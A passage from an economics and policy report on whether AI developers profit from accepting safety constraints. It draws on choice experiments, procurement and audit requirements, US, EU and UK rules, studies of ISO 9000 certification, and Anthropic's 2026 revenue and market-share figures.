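Anthropic's reputation for safety might still win trust before a customer tries the product. The best evidence on this concerns individuals rather than businesses. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Zou works at Profound, which sells companies data on how AI assistants present their brands. Among people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini, Google's assistant, among the equivalent groups. Claude therefore had no lead in trust among people who knew of it but did not use it. The figure among Claude users was 76%, either because using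 Claude may build trust or because people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

### How a choice experiment puts a price on a feature

A survey can show that 51% of buyers care about privacy without showing whether they would pay more for it. Choice experiments try to measure whether they would. *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) reports a good example with professional buyers. Between September 2020 and March 2021, 114 German radiologists chose between hypothetical AI tools for medical scans.

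Each tool had five features: the type of supplier, the task, the quality, the time saved and the price, which was €3, €6 or €9 per scan. A tool of the "same" quality found the abnormalities the radiologist would find, while a "better" tool found some the radiologist would miss even after a long inspection. Each radiologist chose ten times between two tools, with the option of taking neither.

Von Wedel and Hagist then estimated a weight for every feature. The weights for one tool add up to its total appeal, V, with the price weight multiplied by the price. The model assumes that the chance of choosing tool A over tool B and no tool is

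P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(V_none))

The best-fitting weights were 0.242 for better quality, −0.242 for the same quality and −0.161 for each euro of price. The price premium for better quality is the difference in appeal divided by the appeal lost per euro:

premium = (0.242 + 0.242) / 0.161 ≈ €3 per scan

An average radiologist would therefore be as likely to choose the better tool at €6 as the other at €3, if the tools were otherwise identical. The paper's own figure for this difference is €1.51 because it compares the better quality with the midpoint between the two quality levels. The full €3 difference is about 5% of the €65 that German statutory insurance paid for a CT scan.

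The radiologists valued speed more, and would pay €5.16 for a tool that made their work 50% faster instead of 10% faster. Von Wedel and Hagist point out that German outpatient practices earn by volume, so radiologists bring in more money by working faster but not by being more accurate. The type of supplier had no statistically significant effect.

The experiment left out a third quality level, "worse". Radiologists who helped design the study had avoided every tool with that label, whatever else it offered. Some reliability may therefore be a condition of buying, in which case a price premium cannot measure its value. A developer that met the condition would keep the whole sale, which could be worth far more than €3.

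### Other estimates

*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) estimated how much people would pay to be able to check an AI system's advice. Participants in a financial game paid an average of 1.005 game coins for advice without an explanation and 1.774 coins, or 76.5% more, for advice with an explanation or information about the system's performance. This suggests that auditability can earn a premium when it helps the buyer directly, but a percentage increase on a small sum in a game is a poor guide to what a company would pay for a software contract.

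Health care has the largest collection of such experiments. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies of patients, clinicians and the public. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 settings, while privacy came last in five of the studies. The reviewers classed only one of the 163 features in the experiments as safety, and it came last in its study. People in one Australian experiment did place a high value on limiting what AI may do, and would pay US$79 for radiotherapy in which AI assists clinicians instead of acting autonomously. They would pay only $2 for a requirement that they consent to AI's use of their data.

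A larger sample of professionals comes from farming. Zia, Gardezi and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing discrete choice experiments to elicit preferred configurations of trustworthy AI*, offered 771 North American crop advisers three AI tools that varied in cost, accuracy, precision and ownership of the farm's data. The advisers chose the cheapest tool, at $0 to $4 per acre a year, about 45% of the time and the most accurate, at $60 to $80, 10% of the time. They chose none of the tools a quarter of the time. The design makes it hard to estimate what advisers would pay for data ownership. The mid-priced tool always gave the data to the supplier alone and the most expensive always shared it with the user, so a preference about ownership can't be distinguished from a preference about the tool.

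The closest experiment to an ordinary business purchase is Chen (2025), *Bridging the AI Adoption Gap*. In it, 512 American owners of small and medium-sized businesses chose between versions of AI software for supply-chain risks. The versions differed in monthly fee, how early they gave warnings, whether they included a compliance module and whether data stayed in a chosen location. One group of owners cared mainly about the fee, and another valued early warnings and compliance. Chen suggests selling compliance features in a mid-priced plan and data localisation in a premium one, which would let developers charge more to buyers who want these features without losing the others.

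None of these experiments covers an enterprise buying a frontier model, and none estimates what buyers would pay for a developer to prevent misuse or delay a release. A useful experiment would have purchasing managers choose between models that differ in price, accuracy, outside audits, data retention and monitoring for criminal use. Their choices could show separately how much they would pay to protect their own companies and to protect others.

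Zou's consumer survey, which included a choice experiment, suggests that some of those values could be negative. Users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations out of model training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review. A developer that investigates suspected criminals may need staff to read conversations, so this constraint, though it protects the public, could make the product less attractive to law-abiding customers. However, the experiment asked about human review in general, and people might object less if they knew that reviewers looked only at suspicious accounts.

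### Stated and actual choices

People can overstate what they would buy when the purchase is hypothetical. In the radiology experiment, respondents had an estimated 81% chance of choosing an average tool over none, but only 35% of them said they planned to invest in AI, and another 46% were unsure. Some may have preferred the hypothetical tools to those on the market, but a sales forecast based on the experiment would probably have been too high.

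Radiologists who ran their own practice or headed a hospital department were more sensitive to price than the others, and the estimates imply that they would pay roughly a third less for any given feature. Surveys of AI buyers could likewise understate the importance of price if respondents don't control the budget. Menlo asked technical leaders, who may recommend a model that the finance department then rejects as too expensive. This is less of a concern for the a16z survey, because all its respondents were vice presidents or more senior.

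More than 80% of the consumers Zou surveyed were concerned about how developers use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Ignorance may explain part of this gap, since about 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained models on their conversations. Those who did know had taken more protective measures, even after Zou controlled for their level of concern. A company with lawyers and a security team probably knows more about its supplier's policies, so its purchases may match its stated concerns more closely.

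Choice experiments can predict behaviour well in some settings. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices. But none of the 27 health studies in their review checked its results against what people bought. For AI models, such a check would need records of real purchases in which safety features and prices varied separately, but developers usually change both when they release a new model.

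## What companies and governments require before they buy

Supplier questionnaires, contracts and procurement rules are better evidence of demand for security than surveys are, because a buyer that requires security may have to give up a supplier it would have liked to use, a risk it doesn't take by answering a survey. They are still imperfect evidence, because lawyers copy clauses from one contract to the next and a buyer that badly wants a product may waive a requirement.

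### One purchase, from questionnaire to contract

Suppose a bank in the European Union wants an AI model to summarise loan applications and draft letters to applicants. Many real banks work through the same documents as this hypothetical one.

The bank first sends the developer a security questionnaire, which can run to hundreds of questions. It asks where the developer stores data, which employees can read it and whether the developer trains new models on customers' prompts. The answers are only the developer's claims, although a false one could give the bank grounds to sue.

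The bank then asks for a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the developer's controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, they test whether the controls worked over several months, for example by checking whether each former employee in a sample lost access on time. Every report covers security, but the developer decides whether to add privacy or confidentiality, and which of its products the accountants examine. The accountants may also list failures, so the bank has to read the report and not just confirm that it exists.

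An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is more specific to AI. The standard, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks to people and society, and how it corrects problems. An outside certifier examines these procedures, returns for yearly checks and repeats the full audit after three years. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, so a certified developer could still release a model that often invents facts.

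The bank therefore runs its own trial, perhaps on several hundred old loan files its staff have already summarised. A more reliable model can win this trial whatever certificates its rivals have. If the model will act as an agent that opens files and sends letters, the bank's auditors also want activity logs they can store themselves, because a rejected applicant may complain years later.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial companies since January 2025, requires audit rights in contracts for technology that supports a critical or important function. The buyer, its appointed auditor and its regulator must all be able to inspect the supplier. Buyers can share the cost of an audit or use the supplier's certificates, but for these functions they may not rely on certificates alone indefinitely.

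The contract also contains an indemnity, a promise by the developer to pay if a third party makes certain claims against the bank. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that AI suppliers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. But the standard indemnities from large developers mainly cover copyright claims, so if the model misreads an applicant's income and the bank wrongly refuses a loan, the bank will usually bear most of the loss.

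| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | What the developer will state in writing | Whether the statements are true |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | How well selected controls worked over a period | The model's accuracy, and products outside the report |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That the developer has procedures for managing AI risks | Whether a particular model is safe or accurate |
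| Activity logs | Which recorded actions users and agents took, and when | Why the model made a mistake |
| Audit rights | That the bank and its regulator may inspect | Everything, until someone uses the right |
| Indemnity | That the developer will pay for specified claims | Whether it can afford to, and all other losses |

Tomei and colleagues offer a simple formula for what this paperwork is worth to a buyer:

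risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

A project is worth E(X) − λσ(X) to a buyer, where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Say a bank expects to gain €10 million from a project, with a σ of €6 million and a λ of 0.5. The project is then worth €7 million to the bank. If audits, logs and an indemnity reduce σ to €4 million, the project is worth €8 million, so the bank should be willing to pay up to €1 million for them.

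As Tomei and colleagues point out, E(X) leaves out externalities unless the buyer deliberately adds them. The bank's paperwork also contains little about harm to outsiders, apart from ISO/IEC 42001, which calls for developers to consider effects on society. Like the surveys, a bank's purchasing process is therefore evidence of demand mainly for constraints that protect the buyer.

### What US agencies must ask for

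The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. If a system has a large effect on people's rights or safety, such as one that helps decide benefit claims, the agency must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. It tells them to bar suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid depending on one supplier. Both memoranda favor developers that accept constraints protecting the buyer, because an agency can meet its own duties more easily if the developer already tests and documents its models.

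Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes a July 2025 order that agencies buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. In December, OMB issued guidance that required suppliers to document and disclose more about their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Most buyers want accuracy anyway, but the neutrality requirement is harder for a developer to plan for, because officials could decide that safety training they dislike violates it.

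The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, turned these policies into a contract clause in 2026. The first draft would have prevented developers from imposing use restrictions on the government. The law firm Baker Botts noted that suppliers would have had to grant an irrevocable licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose", and that the clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms. The draft appeared soon after the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products over its restrictions on military use, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

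Industry objected, and GSA dropped that licence in June. Crowell & Moring explain that the revised draft limited government use to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. Under that wording, a developer could exclude some uses by negotiating a narrow purpose at the start, but the agency could choose another supplier instead.

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar product that handles government data. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes several terms that favour a careful developer:

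- The supplier must tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less truthful.
- The government may test the model for safety, truthfulness, bias and "unsolicited ideological content".
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.

The first of these terms makes guardrails part of what the government has paid for, so a developer would break the contract if it quietly loosened them to make its model comply with more requests.

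The clause is less favorable to constraints that the government does not want, because it overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A developer therefore cannot rely on its standard terms to forbid a use if those terms conflict with the clause. GSA also kept some of the language on neutrality. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that GSA removed the list of "unbiased AI principles" but that suppliers must still provide documentation tied to them on request. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

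The main suppliers in many of these contracts are not AI developers. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the first draft, the company would have had to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with every provision, even though its only agreement with that developer was a set of non-negotiable online terms. The final clause calls for such companies to make "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, and to provide attestations from them and records of the vetting. A frontier developer that gives its resellers this paperwork is easier to buy from. Its auditability saves them time and may determine which model they build on.

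GSA also capped what a supplier must pay towards the cost of removing its system if the government ends a contract because of the supplier's failings. The cap is 25% of the value of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. The first draft had no cap and gave suppliers no chance to fix the problem first.

Some suppliers still consider the terms too demanding. Palantir, which sells data software to governments, had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thinks parts of the final version could keep technology companies out of government work. If some do stay away, those that comply will face less competition, which is another way to profit from accepting constraints.

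Safety work does not help a developer meet nationality requirements. The first draft of GSA's contract clause banned foreign AI. The June version asked contractors to maximize their use of models that American companies develop and control. The final version relaxed the foreign-control terms for models whose code, weights and training data are all public, but not for models with only public weights, such as the best-known open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

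### The White House accord

The federal document that deals most directly with public-protecting constraints is not a purchasing rule. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

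1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do during training and use, including dangers from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and make sure that problems are fixed.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has until December 31, 2026 to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's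 first compliance review by the same date.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and receive no findings for a year.

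An accord audit would test for things a SOC 2 report doesn't cover, such as whether a model breaks into computer systems it was not supposed to access. Buyers could use the results to compare developers, but only if they can see them and the auditors apply similar tests. Having an auditor will not distinguish the six signatories from one another, because they have all promised to hire one. If buyers start to expect an auditor, not having one could count against Microsoft, Amazon or Chinese developers, none of which signed. Buyers would also have reason to ask how strict an auditor was, since each developer picks and pays its own.

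### Rules in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires everyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to meet constraints that protect the public, regardless of who the buyer is or what they ask for. The developer must write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

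| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| August 2, 2027 | Models already on sale before August 2025 must comply |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for many high-risk uses, including credit scoring, after EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them from August 2026 |

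The last date matters to the bank in the example. The high-risk rules may not cover summarising a loan application, but they would cover scoring the applicant. If the bank used the system for scoring, it would need much more from its supplier on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories with the most capable models promise to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release and, with some exceptions, have independent outsiders evaluate the model. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. No major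 Chinese developer was on the European Commission's first list of signatories.

The code could be more helpful to buyers. Developers send their full safety reports to the AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. This makes it hard for a bank to tell which signatory did the best safety work, even though it can find out who signed.

The Act is close to the common rule described earlier. It removes much of the competitive disadvantage of accepting these constraints, but it also removes the chance to charge extra for accepting them.

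### Rules in the United Kingdom

British public buyers work under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025. The Act separates conditions of participation, which a supplier either meets or fails, from award criteria, which the buyer uses to score the remaining bids. Security certificates are usually conditions of participation. Since 2014, for example, central government has required Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, for many contracts that involve personal data or IT. Safety work beyond the minimum can win a contract only if the buyer includes it in the award criteria and weights it heavily enough to offset a higher price.

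Suppliers of health software to the National Health Service (NHS) must follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0129. It requires them to appoint a qualified clinician responsible for safety, keep a log of hazards and write a case for why the product is safe to use. In April 2025, NHS England published guidance applying the standard to AI tools that listen to consultations and write the doctor's notes. Within about two months, it warned that NHS organisations were widely using tools that did not comply.

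That warning shows how much practice can differ from the written rules. Doctors wanted to save time, and suppliers that had skipped the safety work were already selling to them. A compliant supplier in this period paid to meet the standard and still had to compete with those that ignored it.

### When meeting a requirement pays

An entry requirement is one that every serious supplier meets. Meeting it earns no price premium, because the buyer can get the same thing from another bidder, but it may still be very profitable. Suppose four developers compete for a contract worth €2 million in profit, each has an equal chance, and the buyer rejects anyone without a certificate that costs €100,000. A certified developer earns €400,000 on average after paying for the certificate, whereas without it the developer would earn nothing.

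A developer that already meets a buyer's standard gains nothing by spending another €100,000 to exceed it unless the buyer can see the difference and cares about it. Entry requirements therefore make careless suppliers improve to the minimum but give careful ones little reason to exceed it.

A feature that sets a supplier apart can quickly become an entry requirement. Microsoft promised in September 2023 to defend business customers of its AI assistants against copyright claims. Google made a similar promise in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 spread almost as fast among the big suppliers. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, and Google and Microsoft obtained theirs at about the same time.

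A rival can draft an indemnity in weeks, but it may need years to build a model that makes fewer mistakes or a system that keeps no customer data. Any constraint that earns a lasting premium will probably be one that takes this long to copy.

### Evidence from older certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on profits over several years. Economists have had much longer to study the ISO 9000 family of quality management standards, which also certify a company's procedures rather than its products.

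*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, sales and employment grew by roughly a tenth more at the adopters.

*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) followed listed American manufacturers from 1987 to 1997 and compared each newly certified company with uncertified ones similar in size, industry or earlier profitability. Three years after certification, the certified companies had a higher return on assets (profit as a share of what a company owns) than every comparison group. Much of the gap arose because the uncertified companies did worse over time while the certified ones roughly held steady.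 If buyers required certification, certified companies would keep customers that the others lost, which would produce this pattern.

Both results could arise even if certification had no effect, because better companies may be more likely to seek it. Heras, Dick and Casadesús (2002) compared 400 certified companies in Spain's Basque Country with 400 uncertified ones. The certified companies were more profitable, but they had been so before certification, and the researchers found no sign that they improved afterwards. Levine and Toffel, like Corbett and his co-authors, reduce this problem by choosing comparison companies with similar records, but they can match companies only on what they can measure. For example, a company may seek a certificate because a large new customer has demanded it, and that customer's orders would then look like an effect of the certificate.

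*The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed American factories over 11 years and found that certified ones grew faster, but improvements in their operations did not explain the growth. The effect was larger in industries where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. This suggests that the certificate worked mainly by reassuring buyers. The result is encouraging for AI developers who hope auditability will bring in revenue, but it gives less reason to think certification improves the work itself.

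The advantage also seems to fade as more companies adopt a standard. Benner and Veloso (2008), in *ISO 9000 Practices and Financial Performance*, studied car industry suppliers and found that those that adopted ISO 9000 after most of their competitors did not gain financially.

If AI follows the same pattern, ISO/IEC 42001 certification should already do little to help Anthropic, Google or Microsoft win customers. Their buyers know them well, can test their models directly and can see that all three are certified. A start-up that builds on one of their models and sells to hospitals has more to gain from certification, because few hospitals will know anything else about the company.

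## What revenue and market share show

If buyers reward the best-known AI developers for accepting constraints, the reward should appear in their sales. Anthropic presents safety as central to its business, and its sales have grown enormously. This growth is the strongest single piece of evidence for the view that safety increases sales.

### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and added third-quarter results a week later. The annual figures below come from *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (IANS, 2026), and the quarterly figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

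| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, confirmed from the filing that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The third-quarter figure replaces an earlier figure of $16.8 billion.

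Much of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had. Its net revenue retention, which is existing customers' current spending as a percentage of what they spent a year earlier, was about 900% at the end of September. PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140% to 170% before the filing. If the 900% rate applied to all third-quarter revenue, customers from a year earlier would have supplied about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion.

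Net revenue retention is a poor measure of loyalty. Suppose ten customers each spent $1 million last year, then five left and the other five raised their spending to $18 million each. Retention would be 900% even though half the customers had gone. Anthropic's figure shows that its customers as a group used Claude for far more work, but not why they chose Claude in the first place.

Anthropic suggests in its prospectus that its safety-focused positioning may attract enterprises, and Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that enterprises want. The prospectus deserves more weight than the interview because investors can sue over false statements in it. But a claim that something "may" attract customers is hard to disprove, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of how many customers it attracted this way.

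### Market shares

Estimates of each developer's market share differ widely because they measure different things. Menlo Ventures (2025), an Anthropic investor, asked technical leaders in mid-2025 how much of their AI use in working products went to each developer, not what they spent. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports the results of a January 2026 survey by a16z, an OpenAI investor, which asked about spending, but only at large companies.

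Ramp, a corporate card and finance software company, counts a business as having adopted a developer's products if the business paid that developer anything during the month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The January figures below come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), and the October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

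| Source and date | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Share of model use in working products | 32% | 25% | 20% | Meta 9%, DeepSeek 1% |
| a16z, January 2026, in The Decoder | Large companies using the developer's models in working products | 44% | 78% | Not given | Not given |
| a16z, forecast for 2026, in The Decoder | Share of large companies' spending on models | 18% | 53% | 18% | 11% in total |
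| Ramp, January 2026 | US businesses paying the developer | 19.5% | 35.9% | 4.5% | Not given |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | US businesses paying the developer | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given | xAI 6.3% |

Menlo and a16z each found that the developer they had invested in was ahead. This may be due to their samples rather than dishonesty, since Menlo's included AI start-ups, which write a lot of software, while a16z's consisted of large companies. Ramp's records for January also show that OpenAI had more business customers than Anthropic, as a16z found. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

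Payment records do not rely on respondents, who may guess or flatter themselves, but they have other faults. A business with one $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends $10 million. A company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud pays Amazon, so Ramp may miss the purchase. Google's 4.5% is probably too low because many companies get its Gemini models through an office software or cloud contract. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and Ramp has an interest in companies worrying about their AI bills because it sells a tool for managing AI spending.

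Ramp's figures from early and late 2026 may not be comparable either. Between April and June, Anthropic's share rose by 8 points and OpenAI's by 7, although each moved by less than 1.5 points in June itself. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) said in May that Ramp tracked more than 50,000 businesses, while Benaich's figure in October was more than 85,000. A change in the sample could have raised both shares at once. Anthropic was ahead before and after the jump, so its lead is more reliable than the size of its gains.

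Anthropic also leads OpenAI on revenue. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, comes to $68 billion. During that quarter, people with knowledge of OpenAI's finances said its annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*. Accounting explains some of the gap. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* points out that Anthropic reports revenue gross, which makes it look larger beside companies that report net. If a reseller charges a customer $100 for Claude and keeps $20, gross accounting records $100 of revenue and net accounting records $80. Accounting could explain the whole gap only if resellers kept about 40% of Anthropic's gross revenue, which is unlikely.

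Chinese open-weight models have a small share of the American market. Companies often reach them through platforms that offer hundreds of models, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that 3.6% of businesses paid such a platform in August. Some of those businesses used it only for American models, so the share paying to use Chinese models is probably lower. But Ramp can't see companies that download a model and run it on their own machines.

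### Other explanations for the growth

Claude's coding ability explains the timing of Anthropic's rise better than the company's reputation for safety does. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it cared too little about safety, so Anthropic already had that reputation in 2023, when its revenue was $41 million. Menlo dates the company's rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, according to heise. That year Anthropic's share of the enterprise market rose from 12% to 24% while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 34%, according to Menlo figures quoted by Willison. Menlo said some enterprises had switched from OpenAI's GPT-4 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the best model available.

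The makeup of spending also supports this explanation. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October 2026. About 1% of businesses supplied 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earned from companies in Ramp's data, and most of those businesses were venture-backed start-ups in technology, finance and technical services. Anthropic's revenue therefore depends heavily on what software engineers at such companies look for in a model. Menlo itself concluded that "performance dictates vendor choice" (BigDATAwire, 2025).

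The timing does not rule out a role for safety. A bank might consider only developers it trusts and then choose the most capable. If it bought from Anthropic once Claude became the best model, the sale would look like a reward for capability alone, but Anthropic would not have won it without the bank's trust. In that case the sale depends on both safety and capability, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused the growth. It would be more useful to know how many buyers choose this way.

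Anthropic also concentrated on businesses while OpenAI built a huge consumer audience. Kharazian thinks xAI is now following a similar path, with a strong coding product and then a popular agent for more general work. If xAI succeeds, it will show that a company can win business customers with this strategy without Anthropic's reputation for caution.

Cloud distribution helped Anthropic reach large companies, which can buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft without taking on a new supplier. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes those three at least $269 billion for computing power. But OpenAI had a similar advantage through Microsoft, so distribution alone cannot explain why Anthropic overtook it.

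Low prices can't explain the rise, because Claude cost more than its rivals for much of it. Part of that higher price could be a premium for safety, and sales of Anthropic's Fable 5 model give some indication of how large that premium might be. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* called Fable the best-performing model on the market in the summer of 2026, at about twice the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A month after its release, Fable made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) reported that Fable's share of businesses' spending on Anthropic had stalled at 11% by late August. For most uses, higher performance and Anthropic's reputation together were not worth double the price. Price may not have been the only obstacle, because some buyers also objected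 to Fable's data retention rule.

Anthropic's revenue also depends on how much computing power it can get. In the spring of 2026 a shortage made its service worse, according to *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*. A developer short of computing power sells less than its customers want, so its sales may jump when it gets more, even if nobody's opinion of it has changed. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. It gave this as the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. Revenue was a record that quarter, but the return to a constraint depends on profit.

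### The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to a period in which Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, and people disliked three Anthropic releases, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Mowshowitz also mentioned Fable's data rules and the claim that customers use less AI in the summer, and thought growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter.

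Anthropic disclosed that price reductions and contractual discounts had taken about $600 million off its growth between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise the growth rate only from 47% to 52%, so the cuts directly explain little of the slowdown. They may have prevented a larger slowdown by keeping customers who would otherwise have left.

Other evidence points to pressure on the whole industry. In Ramp's data, the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early autumn. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. Among the 1% of businesses that spent most heavily on AI, median spending per employee fell by about 10% in August, although many engineers are on holiday then. Customers were already complaining about cost before the summer. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports an AI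 consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month.

OpenAI did well in the same period, which makes an industry-wide explanation incomplete. Its annualised revenue rose by 35% during the third quarter, after it released GPT-5.6 in July. That figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 47%, because it measures growth since the start of the quarter, while Anthropic's compares total revenue for two whole quarters. A company that grew rapidly in May and June could report a much higher total for the third quarter even if its sales had barely risen since July.

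The quarterly accounts can't show how much of the slowdown came from stronger rivals and how much from the data rule, because everything happened within about three months. If rivals caused most of it, Anthropic's reputation for safety gave its revenue only limited protection, but if the data rule caused much of it, a constraint was partly responsible for the slower growth.

### When a rival's model is as good or better

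A developer whose customers value safety should keep them even when a rival's model is better, because a reputation for safety changes more slowly than capability, which shifts with every release. The third quarter comes closest to testing this, but the test is imperfect because Fable still led on performance, according to Ramp.

Anthropic's share of American businesses rose from 42.4% in June to 43.8% in August and 44.8% in October, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. OpenAI's share rose more slowly over the same months, from 39.5% to 40.6%.

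This looks like loyalty, but most of those customers were also paying OpenAI. In October 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, which adds up to 85.4%, yet only 56.8% paid for any AI at all. At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore have paid both:

44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6

That is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. A company with both subscriptions can move most of its work from one to the other and still count as a customer of each.

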